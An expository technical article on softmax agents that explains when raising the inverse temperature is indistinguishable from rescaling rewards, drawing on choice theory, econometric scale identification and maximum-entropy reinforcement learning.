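# Temperature annealing and time-varying reward rescaling in softmax agents: when they are equivalent and when they are not

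## Softmax agents, temperature and what an observer sees

A softmax agent chooses actions at random, but picks higher-valued actions more often. Its inverse temperature sets how closely its choices follow the values. Designers of learning software often raise the inverse temperature during training, a practice known as annealing or cooling, which makes the agent's behaviour less random. Increasing the rewards while the inverse temperature stays fixed also makes behaviour less random. Whether an observer who sees only the behaviour can tell these two changes apart depends on whether the agent plans ahead, whether it learns from past rewards, and how exactly the rewards change.

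Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent acts, receives rewards and adjusts its behavior. A state is everything about the agent's current situation that affects what happens next. A reward is the number the agent receives after an action. A policy is a rule that gives each action a probability in each state. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so with γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away counts as 8.1 now. The value of an action, Q(a), is the total discounted reward the agent expects if it takes that action now and then follows its policy. In a one-step choice, which has no later consequences, Q(a) is the expected immediate reward.

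Entropy measures how random a policy is in a given state. Its formula is H = −Σ π(a) log π(a), where π(a) is the probability of action a. Entropy is zero when one action has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log n, when all n actions are equally likely.

### The rule

A softmax agent, which many authors call a Boltzmann agent, chooses action a with probability

π(a) = exp(β Q(a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(b)).

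Here β is the inverse temperature, a positive number, and 1/β is the temperature. The sum runs over all available actions and makes the probabilities add up to one. For three actions with values 2, 1 and 0, the rule gives:

| β | Action worth 2 | Action worth 1 | Action worth 0 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% | 1.02 |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 0.83 |
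| 2 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 0.44 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% | under 0.01% | 0.04 |

When β is near 0, the agent mostly ignores the values and chooses almost uniformly. As β grows without limit, the agent approaches always choosing the best action, or splitting its choices evenly among the best actions if several tie.

The temperature, 1/β, can also be read as the rate at which the agent trades expected value for entropy. Among all possible policies for a one-step choice, the softmax policy maximises expected value plus 1/β times entropy, so an agent with a high temperature behaves as though it valued randomness for its own sake. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017) prove a slightly more general version in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*. They rewrite the objective as a constant minus a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's policy and the softmax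 policy. This divergence measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only when they are identical, so every other policy scores lower on the objective.

Log-odds make the rule easier to handle. The odds of a against b are the ratio of their probabilities, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. Dividing π(a) by π(b) cancels the sum in the denominator and leaves exp(β Q(a)) / exp(β Q(b)). Taking logarithms gives

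log [π(a) / π(b)] = β × (Q(a) − Q(b)).

For a softmax agent, the log-odds of two actions equal the inverse temperature β times the difference in their values. In the table's fourth row, β is 2 and the best action's value is 1 higher than the middle one's, so the log-odds are 2 and the odds are about 7.4 to 1, which matches the probabilities of 86.7% and 11.7%. Adding the same constant to every value doesn't change the difference, so it doesn't change the odds. The odds between two actions also don't depend on any other action, so removing the worst one changes the percentages of the other two but not the odds between them.

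### Where the rule comes from

The psychologist Duncan Luce started from that last property. His 1959 Choice Axiom requires that the probability of picking an option from a menu equal the probability of first narrowing the menu to a smaller set that contains it, times the probability of then picking it from that set. This amounts to requiring that the odds between two options not depend on what else is on offer. Luce proved that if the axiom holds, and no option has zero probability against any other, then every option a has a number v(a) such that its choice probability is proportional to exp(v(a)). *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2021) restates the theorem and notes that v is unique up to an additive constant. The softmax rule is Luce's rule with v(a) = β Q(a), but the theorem does not determine how to split v into β and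 Q.

Luce later praised his axiom as "a canon of probabilistic rationality". *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues, 2021) proves that, if options may have zero probability, the axiom describes an agent that first keeps only the options that are best by some consistent ranking and then applies Luce's rule to them. The agent with infinite β, which never errs, is one example.

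The softmax rule can also be derived from noise in the agent's judgement. Thurstone proposed in 1927 that each option produces a fluctuating impression, and that a person picks whichever is strongest at the moment of choice. He gave the fluctuations a normal distribution. Holman and Marley later found that the double exponential, or Gumbel, distribution reproduces Luce's rule exactly, as Yellott (1977) recounts in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*. In the notation used here, the agent picks the action with the largest Q(a) + ε(a)/β, where the ε(a) are independent standard Gumbel draws. The noise has a standard deviation of about 1.28/β, so a colder agent's judgement is less noisy.

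Economists know this version as the multinomial logit model. Daniel McFadden built it from the work of Thurstone, Marschak and Luce to predict how people travel. In Access Magazine, he recalled its first serious test. Before San Francisco's BART railway opened, his team forecast that it would carry 6.3 per cent of work trips, while the official forecast was about 15 per cent. The actual figure in 1975 was 6.2 per cent. McFadden added that the team had been right partly for the wrong reasons, since it had overestimated both how far people would walk to a station and how many would keep using buses.

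The word "temperature" comes from physics. In the Gibbs distribution, a system in contact with a heat bath occupies a state with probability proportional to exp(−energy/temperature), in suitable units. Low energy corresponds to high value in a softmax agent. At high temperatures the system moves among all its states, and as it cools it settles into those with the lowest energy.

### Why designers cool their agents

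The cooling schedule also comes from physics. *Adaptive Stochastic Resource Control* (2014) applies the softmax rule to costs instead of rewards, so the exponent has a minus sign, as it does in physics. The paper recommends lowering the temperature over time, for example at a logarithmic rate, as in simulated annealing, a 1980s optimisation method that imitates the slow cooling of a material.

The purpose of annealing is to explore first and exploit later. A new agent has poor estimates of what its actions are worth, and if it trusts them at once, it may never try the best action. Hu, Abbeel and Fox (2021) argue in *Count-Based Temperature Scheduling for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* that the inverse temperature β should be low while the value estimates are unreliable and should rise as evidence accumulates. One schedule they discuss makes β proportional to the number of training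 steps so far. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), all the agents share one temperature, which changes on a fixed schedule and then stays at its final level for the rest of training.

It is hard to choose how fast to raise β_t. *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues, 2017) studies the simplest setting, a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options whose average payoffs it does not know. With two options whose averages differ by Δ, even an agent that already knows the averages picks the worse one with probability 1/(1 + exp(β_t Δ)) in round t. To keep its total losses growing only logarithmically with the number of rounds, the best attainable order of growth, it must raise β_t at a rate of about (log t)/Δ. But the paper also constructs a two-option problem in which any agent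 with β_t above 2 log t from the first round onward has expected losses that grow in proportion to time, because a few unlucky early draws can steer it away from the better option. When Δ is below one half, the required β_t eventually exceeds 2 log t. A schedule that stays at β = 1 for an initial stretch and then jumps avoids this problem, but setting it requires knowing Δ and the number of rounds in advance.

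An observer cannot assume that a softmax agent's temperature is being lowered. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that experimenters generally reduce the temperature over time, but the older survey *Reinforcement Learning* cautions that the method works poorly when values are close together and that the schedule needs careful manual tuning. The experiments in *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) use fixed temperatures because earlier tests had found no practical advantage in decreasing them.

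### One month, two explanations

Suppose an agent chooses between the same two options, A and B, many times a day for a month. It picks A 73 per cent of the time on the first day and 95 per cent on the last. Its log-odds of picking A have risen from about 1 to about 3.

One explanation is that A was always worth 1 more than B and the agent became less random, with β rising from 1 to 3. The other is that β stayed at 1 and the agent came to care more about the reward, with a growing multiplier raising A's advantage from 1 to 3. (Both assume that the agent knew the two rewards from the start. A learning agent might also have revised its estimate of A.) The log-odds are the product of β and A's advantage, so an observer can tell from the record that the product tripled but not which term changed.

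Published versions of the rule suggest different interpretations but predict the same choices. In their paper on preference discovery, Cerreia-Vioglio and Maccheroni write the agent's criterion as a fixed utility plus noise of changing size, which suggests falling randomness. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues write the same criterion as a value multiplied by β plus noise of fixed size, which suggests strengthening motivation. For the one-step case, Schulman and colleagues remark in passing that one can eliminate the temperature by rescaling the rewards.

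Economists who fit such models usually settle the matter by assumption. In the model of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, the noise level depends on an index t, which is mainly the number of seconds a person has to decide but can also be the number of times the person has met the problem before, as in the month-long case. The researchers prove that, given the utility function, the choices determine the noise level at each t, and they assume that utility does not vary with t. Under that assumption, the month's choices imply that the temperature fell. The assumption is often reasonable, since a traveller's taste for short journeys probably does not triple in four weeks, but it is not derived from the choices.

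### What "observationally identical" means

The observer sees which situation the agent is in and which action it takes, but not β or the reward. Two agents are observationally identical if they give the same action probabilities in every situation the observer can see.

The definition concerns probabilities, not samples, so no amount of data can distinguish observationally identical agents. Two agents with different choice probabilities can easily produce similar records over a hundred choices, but more data will distinguish them.

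Whether cooling and growing rewards look alike also depends on the range of situations in which the agent is observed. Yellott defined two theories of choice as equivalent for a certain kind of experiment if no possible result of that experiment could lead anyone to reject one in favour of the other. If an experimenter offers options only in pairs, several different noise distributions in Thurstone's scheme match Luce's rule exactly. When the experimenter also offers three options at a time, only the double exponential still matches it. Similarly, anyone who claims that cooling and growing rewards look alike needs to specify whether the observer can vary the options offered, follow the agent through a task of many steps, or intervene on the rewards.

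### When the temperature changes

"The temperature falls over time" can describe three different arrangements, and the comparison with growing rewards comes out differently in each.

The temperature may change between one-step choices. Here β_t is the inverse temperature at decision t. No choice affects the options available later, so the agent has no reason to forecast its own future temperature. The month-long case is of this type.

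The temperature may change between training episodes. An episode is one complete run through a task, such as a single game, and may contain hundreds of linked decisions. The agent plans ahead within a game, but the temperature stays constant until the next game, when it is slightly lower. A slow schedule spread over many thousands of games comes close to this even if it changes the temperature a little at every step, because β hardly changes during any one game.

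The temperature may also change within the period the agent plans over, so that β at the first step differs from β at the fifth. The value of an action now then depends on how random the agent's later choices will be, because later mistakes reduce reward. If the agent's objective includes entropy, the value also depends on how much weight entropy will have at those later steps. It depends, too, on whether the agent foresees the change in temperature.

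The temperature can vary within a plan even if nobody set out to make it do so, as in the method of Hu and colleagues. They set β in each state to 0.01 times the number of times the agent has updated its estimates there. A state with a count of 1,000 gets β = 10 and one with a count of 10 gets β = 0.1, so the temperature can change a hundredfold within a few steps when a plan leads from familiar states to new ones. To compute an action's value, the agent uses the β of the state the action leads to. Hu and colleagues also considered estimates that look several steps ahead and add up the entropy along the way, but they found it unclear which β such a sum should use for past experience gathered under a different policy, and kept to one-step estimates.

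## Why one-step choices cannot distinguish cooling from growing rewards

In a one-step choice, a growing reward factor can reproduce anything that a rising inverse temperature does to an agent's behaviour. The proof takes one line. Let u(a) be the reward for action a, and let β_t follow any schedule at all, starting from β_0. Define the reward factor as c_t = β_t/β_0. Then

exp(β_t u(a)) = exp(β_0 × c_t u(a)).

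The left side is the weight of action a for an agent that cools while its rewards stay fixed. The right side is the weight of a for an agent whose inverse temperature stays at β_0 while its rewards are multiplied by c_t. Since the weights agree for every action, their sums and the choice probabilities agree too. The argument does not require β_t to rise. If it falls or fluctuates, c_t does the same. Conversely, any positive reward factor c_t has a matching schedule, β_t = β_0 c_t.

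Here are both agents choosing among three actions:

| Time | Cooling agent | Agent with growing rewards | Best action | Middle action | Worst action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | β = 0.5, rewards 2, 1, 0 | β = 0.5, rewards 2, 1, 0 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |
| 1 | β = 1, rewards 2, 1, 0 | β = 0.5, rewards 4, 2, 0 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | β = 2, rewards 2, 1, 0 | β = 0.5, rewards 8, 4, 0 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |

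Many other histories give the same percentages. By time 2, β might have doubled to 1 while the rewards doubled to 4, 2 and 0, or β might have halved to 0.25 while the rewards grew eightfold to 16, 8 and 0. In the second case the temperature has doubled, yet the agent chooses the best action far more often than it did at the start. So we can't even tell from the choices whether the temperature rose or fell.

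### The converse

Take any two softmax agents. One has inverse temperature β_t and receives reward u_t(s,a) for action a in state s. The other has β′_t and u′_t(s,a). They are observationally identical if and only if, at each time and in each state,

β_t u_t(s,a) − β′_t u′_t(s,a) = k_t(s),

where k_t(s) is the same for all actions.

If the equation holds, the two agents' products differ only by a constant common to all actions. This constant doesn't change the odds between actions, so both agents choose each action with the same probability.

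Now suppose that the probabilities match. Then so do the log-odds of any two actions a and b:

β_t [u_t(s,a) − u_t(s,b)] = β′_t [u′_t(s,a) − u′_t(s,b)].

Moving the terms in a to one side and those in b to the other gives

β_t u_t(s,a) − β′_t u′_t(s,a) = β_t u_t(s,b) − β′_t u′_t(s,b).

The gap between the two agents' products is therefore the same for a as for b. Since a and b could be any two actions, it is the same for all of them. (The log-odds always exist, because a softmax agent with finite β gives every action some probability.)

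An agent at constant temperature can therefore imitate a cooling agent with fixed rewards only if its rewards equal c_t u(a), up to a constant common to all actions. If only the best action's reward had grown, so that the rewards at time 2 were 8, 1 and 0 with β still at 0.5, the odds of the middle action against the worst would be 1.6 to 1 instead of 7.4 to 1. Such a change alters the reward direction, and an observer can test for it.

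### What the choices determine

Suppose an observer knows the exact choice probabilities at T times, for one state with n actions. Each time gives n − 1 independent log-odds, so the observer has T(n − 1) in total.

If the observer assumes that the reward never changed, the unknowns are T inverse temperatures and n − 1 reward differences. The observer can recover all of these except for one overall factor, because multiplying every β_t by 10 and dividing every reward by 10 leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. In the table, the observer can tell that β quadrupled and that the reward gap between the best and middle actions equals the gap between the middle and worst, but not whether β went from 0.5 to 2 or from 5 to 20. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove the corresponding result for their model, showing that the choices determine the utility function up to an added constant and a positive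 factor.

An observer can also test the assumption that the reward is fixed. With three actions and three times, there are six independent log-odds but only four recoverable quantities, so the log-odds must satisfy two further relations. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues state this requirement as an axiom called Intensity Consistency. Leaving aside any initial bias, if the log-odds of a over b exceed those of c over d at one time, they must do so at every other time. A violation rules out a fixed reward. Passing the test is no evidence of cooling, however, because an agent with a constant temperature and a growing reward factor also passes. With two actions and one state, any record that favours the same option throughout is consistent with a fixed reward.

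If the reward can change freely over time, the observer has one unknown too many at each time and can recover only the products of β_t and the reward differences. For example, suppose β is always 1 and the reward for each action at each time is the logarithm of its observed probability. Since exp(log π) = π, this agent reproduces any record at a constant temperature. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of two fields that infer rewards from behaviour, uses the same construction to show that a reward can fit the choices perfectly without being the true one.

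Researchers in these fields often assume that they know the reward of one action in each state. This removes the added constant, but not the trade-off between reward scale and temperature. If the worst action is worth 0, the rewards may still be 2, 1 and 0 with β = 2, or 8, 4 and 0 with β = 0.5. The observer needs a second known reward to tell these apart. If the middle action is known to be worth 1, its log-odds against the worst action equal β. Rawat and Rust can recover value differences from log-odds because their equation for this step sets the scale of the noise to 1. Without that restriction, the log-odds equal the value differences divided by the temperature.

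### What this does to estimates

The likelihood is the probability that a model assigns to the data, viewed as a function of the model's parameters. Statisticians usually estimate the parameters by finding the values that make it largest. Take one day from the month of choices between A and B. If A is worth d more than B, and the agent picks A in K of N choices, the logarithm of the likelihood is

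K βd − N log(1 + exp(βd)).

β and d appear only as a product. On the last day the agent picked A 95 per cent of the time, so the likelihood is largest wherever βd = log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94. The pairs β = 2.94 with d = 1, β = 1 with d = 2.94, and β = 10 with d = 0.294 all do equally well. Plotted over β and d, the likelihood has a ridge along the curve βd = 2.94, level from end to end. Further data make the sides of the ridge steeper but leave its top flat.

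The standard measure of precision breaks down for the same reason. The information matrix describes how sharply the likelihood curves near its maximum, and its inverse approximates the variances of the estimates in large samples. With p as the probability of picking A, the matrix is Np(1 − p) times

| | β | d |
|---|---|---|
| β | d² | βd |
| d | βd | β² |

The Fisher information matrix for the inverse temperature β and the reward difference d has a determinant proportional to d²β² − (βd)², which is zero. The matrix therefore has no inverse, however many choices are observed. The data contain no information about a change in which β rises by a small percentage and d falls by the same percentage.

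A researcher who wants a single answer has to add something to the choice data, such as a normalisation. Two normalisations can fit the data equally well and still give different answers: fixing β at 1 on both days attributes the whole month's change to the reward, while fixing d at 1 attributes it all to the temperature.

A Bayesian prior, which states how plausible the researcher finds each value before seeing the data, also yields an answer. It isn't much better founded than a normalisation, though it looks less arbitrary. Suppose a researcher gives log β and log d on the last day independent normal priors centred on zero, so that both β and d have a median of 1, and has enough data to fix βd at 3. If the two priors have equal variances, the posterior medians of β and d are both √3, about 1.73, and it looks as though falling randomness and strengthening motivation contributed equally.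 If the prior variance of log β is nine times that of log d, the medians are 2.69 for β and 1.12 for d. Swapping the variances swaps these medians. With equal variances, the posterior standard deviation of log β is 71 per cent of the prior one, and more one-step choices would not reduce it further.

### The scale parameter in econometrics

Economists who study choices among separate options, such as car, bus and train, have long faced the same problem. They usually write an option's value as a weighted sum of measured attributes, such as cost and travel time, where the weights, or coefficients, represent the traveller's tastes. They then multiply the sum by a scale parameter, which is the inverse temperature. Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, notes that data identify only the products of the scale and the coefficients, so researchers commonly set the scale to 1. He adds that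 the scale still exists even when it is unidentified, and that this matters when applying the model in a particular setting.

Several researchers have tried to separate differences in how randomly people choose from differences in how strong their tastes are, by fitting models in which both the scale and the coefficients vary at random from person to person. Hess and Rose reply, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, that the logit model "perfectly confounds scale with taste sensitivity", however elaborate the random variation. If only the scale varies, all the coefficients rise and fall together, and a model with freely correlated random coefficients already allows for that. When the larger model fits better, they argue, it is because multiplying two distributions produces a more flexible shape. The same criticism would apply to a model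 with separate random paths for β_t and c_t. It might well fit better than a simpler model, but the better fit would not show which of the two had changed.

The data do identify the ratio of one coefficient to another. Suppose a traveller's estimated coefficients are −0.1 per minute and −0.5 per pound. A minute then counts as much as 20 pence, so the traveller values time at £12 an hour. If the inverse temperature triples, the coefficients become −0.3 and −1.5, but the value of time is still £12 an hour. *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* (Hess, 2026) makes the general point that a pure scale effect cancels from every such ratio. It also describes reversing the usual normalisation by fixing one coefficient, such as the one on cost, and estimating the scale instead. The model and its likelihood are the same either way.

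### Allison's comparison of men and women

Comparing a single coefficient between two groups or two periods can mislead. In *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, Allison (1999) analysed data on 301 male and 177 female biochemists who had been assistant professors at American universities. He fitted separate logit models for men and women, predicting promotion to associate professor from years in the job, articles published and a few other characteristics. The coefficient on articles was 0.0737 for men and 0.0340 for women, so each additional article went with an increase in the odds of promotion of about 8 per cent for a man and 4 per cent for a woman. A standard test found the difference statistically significant. Men appeared to get roughly twice the benefit from their publications.

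Allison then explained the coefficients by assuming that promotion occurs when an underlying propensity passes a threshold, and that this propensity is a weighted sum of the measured characteristics plus noise of size σ. Under this model, the logit coefficient on a characteristic is its true weight divided by σ. Women's careers in that period were probably more varied than men's, so factors missing from the data may have mattered more for them. A larger σ for women would shrink all their coefficients by the same proportion. The women's coefficients were all closer to zero than the men's, by 14 to 75 per cent.

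So Allison fitted a model in which the true weights are the same for both sexes and only the noise differs. He estimated that the standard deviation of the noise was 26 per cent lower for men than for women. He tested this model against one in which every coefficient could differ, and could not reject equal weights (p = 0.13). When he let both the noise and the effect of articles differ, the difference in the effect of articles was no longer significant. He warned against drawing conclusions about promotion from the example because it used only a few of the available variables.

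This result could also come from unequal weights. Women's promotions would have had the same probabilities if the noise had been equal and every true weight had been 26 per cent smaller for women. Allison concedes that if the true coefficients for women were all 40 per cent below those for men, his tests would probably miss the difference whatever the sample size, because they would attribute all of it to noise. The month-long record poses the same problem, with two periods in place of two sexes. Such a test would, by construction, attribute the change to the agent becoming less random. Letting both the weights and the noise differ doesn't help, because that model always has the same likelihood as one in which only the weights differ.

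Williams (2009), in *Using Heterogeneous Choice Models To Compare Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, argues that Allison's method can have serious problems and should not be used routinely. He places it in a broader class of models that gives researchers more ways to represent the sources of noise. These models can relax some of Allison's assumptions, but none can distinguish a common scaling of all the weights from a change in the noise without some further restriction.

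Allison's case also shows that the temperature in a fitted model may not be a property of the agent. The noise in his model comes from influences on promotions that were missing from his data, so adding variables reduces it. Rawat and Rust describe a similar interpretation, the usual one in economics, in which people always pick their best option and their choices look random only because the observer sees less of the situation than they do. If the agent's preferences depended on the weather, and the observer of the month-long record had started noting it halfway through, the fitted temperature could have dropped that day with no change in the agent.

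### Where the two agents still differ

The identity covers the agents' choices as long as nobody interferes with them. At time 2 in the table, both agents choose the best action 86.7 per cent of the time. Suppose an engineer now sets both inverse temperatures to 1. This lowers the cooling agent's inverse temperature from 2, and its rate of choosing the best action falls back to 66.5 per cent. It raises the inverse temperature of the agent with growing rewards from 0.5, and since that agent's rewards are now 8, 4 and 0, its rate rises to 98.2 per cent.

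People have no such setting, but experimenters can influence how carefully they choose, for instance by changing the deadline, which governs the noise in the model of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues. If someone's choices are less random under long deadlines and more random under short ones, and the deadlines alternate within a single hour, changing tastes are an unlikely explanation. This inference assumes that deadlines affect noise but not motivation, which is plausible for a choice between snacks but perhaps less so for a trader who enjoys the pressure.

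The rewards themselves also differ. Anyone who can inspect the rewards entering a program's choice rule will find 2, 1 and 0 in the cooling agent and 8, 4 and 0 in the agent with growing rewards. With people, the nearest equivalent is to ask them how much they value each option. Hess and Rose accept that scale and taste should be separable when a study has evidence on scale besides the choices, such as a separate set of measurement equations. Ratings of the options could serve as evidence on the rewards, but only if a given rating always stands for the same amount of reward. A person who has come to care four times as much about every option may still rate the best one nine out of ten.

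The two explanations lead to the same predictions for new combinations of the same options at the same date, since those choices depend only on the products of β and the rewards. Their predictions can differ for later dates and new tasks. If the cooling schedule ended at time 2, the agent will go on choosing the best action 86.7 per cent of the time. If instead the reward factor keeps doubling, the agent will choose it 98.2 per cent of the time at time 3. In a new task, temperature still affects the agent's choices, while the reward factor may apply only to the rewards in the old task. Offered two new options worth 1 and 0, the cooling agent with β = 2 picks the better one 88 per cent of the time. The other agent, with β = 0.5 and no factor on the new rewards, picks it 62 per cent of the time.

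## Agents that plan ahead: when the temperature is constant and when it changes

In a one-step choice, behaviour depends only on the product of the inverse temperature and the reward, so increasing the reward factor has the same effect as cooling. An agent that plans ahead chooses by values that also include later rewards and, in many designs, later entropy. If the agent plans as though the present temperature will last, the equivalence still holds exactly. If it plans for the scheduled temperature changes, the equivalence fails unless the discount factor is adjusted to compensate.

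### The soft backup

In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, an agent maximises its discounted reward plus its discounted entropy, with the entropy at each step multiplied by the temperature. Two equations define its values:

Q_t(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V_{t+1}(s′)]

V_t(s) = (1/β_t) log Σ_a exp(β_t Q_t(s,a)).

Here s′ is the next state, and E averages over the states that action a may lead to. The first equation is the soft backup, which computes an action's value from its reward and the discounted soft value of the next state. The second defines the soft value. The agent then picks action a with probability proportional to exp(β_t Q_t(s,a)). In a task with a last step, the agent computes these values backwards from that step, where nothing follows. In an endless task with a constant temperature, the time subscripts disappear and the equations have exactly one solution. Belomestny, Naumov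 and colleagues (2025) state this constant-temperature version in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* and note that it becomes the ordinary Bellman equation, with a maximum in place of the logarithm, as the temperature goes to zero.

The soft value contains entropy, although the formula doesn't show it. Under the softmax rule, log π(a) = β(Q(a) − V). Putting this into the definition of entropy gives H = β(V − Σ π(a) Q(a)), and therefore

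V = Σ π(a) Q(a) + H/β.

So V_t includes the entropy of the choice at step t and, because Q_t contains V_{t+1}, the entropy of every later choice until the task ends. Schulman and colleagues leave the entropy of the choice at step t out of Q_t because it doesn't depend on which action the agent takes. At β = 1, a state with two actions worth 0 each has a soft value of log 2, or 0.69, while a state with only one such action has a soft value of 0.

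Entropy in later states can therefore change which action the agent prefers now. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives a small example in which actions are numbers between −1 and 1. At the start, any negative number leads to a good state and any other number leads to a bad one. In the good state, the agent earns 1 if it picks a number between −0.1 and 0.1, and loses 20 otherwise. In the bad state, it loses 1 whatever it does. The discount factor is 0.99 and the temperature is 1.

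With a continuous range of actions, an integral replaces the sum in the soft value, and a uniform choice over an interval has an entropy equal to the logarithm of the interval's length. In the good state, the agent has to keep its actions within an interval of length 0.2, so the soft value is about 0.99 + log 0.2 = −0.62. In the bad state, it can act at random over an interval of length 2, which gives −0.99 + log 2 = −0.30. The bad state has the higher soft value, so the exact softmax agent heads for the good state only 42 per cent of the time. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a widely used maximum-entropy algorithm, settled on actions leading to the bad state when the researchers trained it on this task. PPO, which they used without the maximum-entropy objective, learned to go to the good state.

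### When the agent expects its temperature to last

A constant-temperature planner uses one value of β for every step of its plan. Multiplying both of its equations by β gives

βQ(s,a) = βr(s,a) + γ E[βV(s′)]

βV(s) = log Σ_a exp(βQ(s,a)).

These are the soft Bellman equations for an agent with inverse temperature 1 and reward βr. They have only one solution, so βQ gives that agent's values. Both agents choose by applying softmax to βQ, so their choice probabilities are the same in every state. More generally, an agent with inverse temperature β_0 and reward (β/β_0)r behaves like an agent with inverse temperature β and reward r, but its values are β/β_0 times as large.

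Annealing between episodes is therefore equivalent to rescaling the reward, even if each episode contains hundreds of linked decisions. Both produce the same probabilities of states and actions. For example, if β is 2 throughout one game and 3 throughout the next, the agent behaves as it would if β stayed at 2 and every reward in the second game were 1.5 times as large.

The factor has to apply to the whole reward. If an engineer multiplies the points for winning by 1.5 but leaves a penalty for each move unchanged, the balance between them shifts. The factor must also apply to any fixed number that the agent uses as the value of the position when it stops planning. In the example of Zhang and colleagues, the agent prefers the bad state at β = 1, but its preference reverses once β exceeds about 1.16. Multiplying the rewards by 1.16 at β = 1 has the same effect, provided that the −20 and the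 −1 are multiplied as well as the 1.

The scaling also works for agents whose objective doesn't include entropy. Some agents compute ordinary optimal values, which assume the best action at every later step, and use the softmax rule only to choose the present action. Multiplying every reward by c multiplies these values by c, because the maximum of several numbers scales by the same factor as the numbers. The exponent βQ therefore changes as if β had been multiplied by c instead. The result also holds for agents whose values average over their own future softmax choices, including mistakes, without an entropy bonus. If Q is consistent with reward r at inverse temperature β, then cQ is consistent with reward cr at β/c, and the choice probabilities are the same.

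In *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022) compared soft values with values that leave out entropy. In one test, the agent moves along a chain of five positions and receives a reward of -0.05 per step until it reaches the far end. At a temperature of 0.2, choosing actions uniformly from an interval of length 2 earns an entropy bonus of about 0.14 per step. This bonus exceeds the penalty, so the agent gains more by wandering than by finishing. SAC with that fixed temperature made hardly any progress. A version that used entropy to choose actions but not to value future states learned the task, and it did as well as SAC or better across a larger set of control tasks.

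The chain also illustrates the scaling. With a penalty of 0.05 per step, wandering stops being worthwhile for an agent that acts nearly at random once the temperature falls below about 0.072, which is 0.05 divided by log 2. If the temperature stays at 0.2 instead, this happens once the penalty exceeds about 0.14. Lowering the temperature from 0.2 to 0.072 and raising the penalty from 0.05 to 0.14 are both changes by a factor of about 2.8.

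A temperature change in the middle of a task doesn't break the equivalence as long as neither agent foresees the changes. Suppose one agent's temperature falls at every step, but it always plans as though the current temperature will last forever. A second agent has a fixed temperature and a reward factor that grows at every step, and it always expects the current factor to last. At step t, the first agent solves the problem with reward r at inverse temperature β_t, and the second solves it with reward (β_t/β_0)r at inverse temperature β_0, so they choose identically.

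Some algorithms impose this arrangement deliberately. *Soft Fitted Q-Iteration without Bellman Completeness* (2025) studies a method that lowers the temperature in stages and repeats its value updates at a fixed temperature within each stage. The analysis separates two sources of error. More stages make the jumps between temperatures smaller, and more updates within each stage bring the values closer to the solution for that temperature. With enough of both, the method nearly solves a constant-temperature problem at each stage, and the scaling applies to each of these problems.

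### Slow cooling as a growing reward scale

*Thermodynamics of Reinforcement Learning Curricula* (Adamczyk, Rojas and Kulkarni, 2026) treats β as a multiplier on the reward to decide how fast an agent should cool. In a curriculum, an agent trains on a gradually changing sequence of tasks, so annealing becomes a curriculum in which only β changes. The paper's agent maximises its long-run average reward plus entropy instead of a discounted sum, but the scaling is the same, since multiplying r + H/β by β gives βr + H.

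Each time β changes, the best policy changes too, and the agent needs time to catch up. The accumulated penalty for this lag is called excess work, a term borrowed from the physics of systems under external control. When β changes slowly, excess work accumulates at a rate of approximately ζ times the square of the speed at which β moves, where ζ is a friction term. To minimize the total excess work of moving from one β to another in a fixed time, the schedule should keep this rate constant, so β should rise at a speed proportional to 1/√ζ. Equivalently, the temperature α = 1/β should fall at a speed proportional to α²/√ζ.

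For annealing, ζ is the sum of the reward's autocovariances. It is large when rewards fluctuate widely and when the fluctuations persist over many steps. The rule therefore lowers the temperature slowly while rewards are fluctuating this way and faster when they settle down.

The researchers tested the rule on Humanoid-v5, a simulated walking robot, using a version of SAC for average rewards. They compared it with SAC's usual automatic temperature adjustment and with constant temperatures of 0.05 and 0.2, averaging five runs of each. The rule performed better than the automatic adjustment, and its results varied less from run to run. The automatic adjustment lowered the temperature quickly at first, which made the policy nearly deterministic, and then had to raise it again, whereas the rule only lowered it. Performance was similar for speed settings from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁴ and for different amounts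 of recent data used to estimate ζ.

This evidence is limited. They tested the temperature rule only on Humanoid-v5 and left a broader set of environments to future work. They estimated ζ from the last 5,000 stored transitions, collected while the policy was changing, whereas the theory requires data from the current policy. The published pseudocode also doesn't quite match the rule, because it increases β in steps proportional to 1/(β√ζ), which adds a factor of 1/β. If ζ stayed constant, β would grow in proportion to time under the stated rule, but with the square root of time under the pseudocode. If the pseudocode describes the program they ran, they tested a more gradual schedule than the one they derived. No run kept the temperature fixed and scaled the reward instead, so the experiment compares cooling schedules and doesn't test the equivalence.

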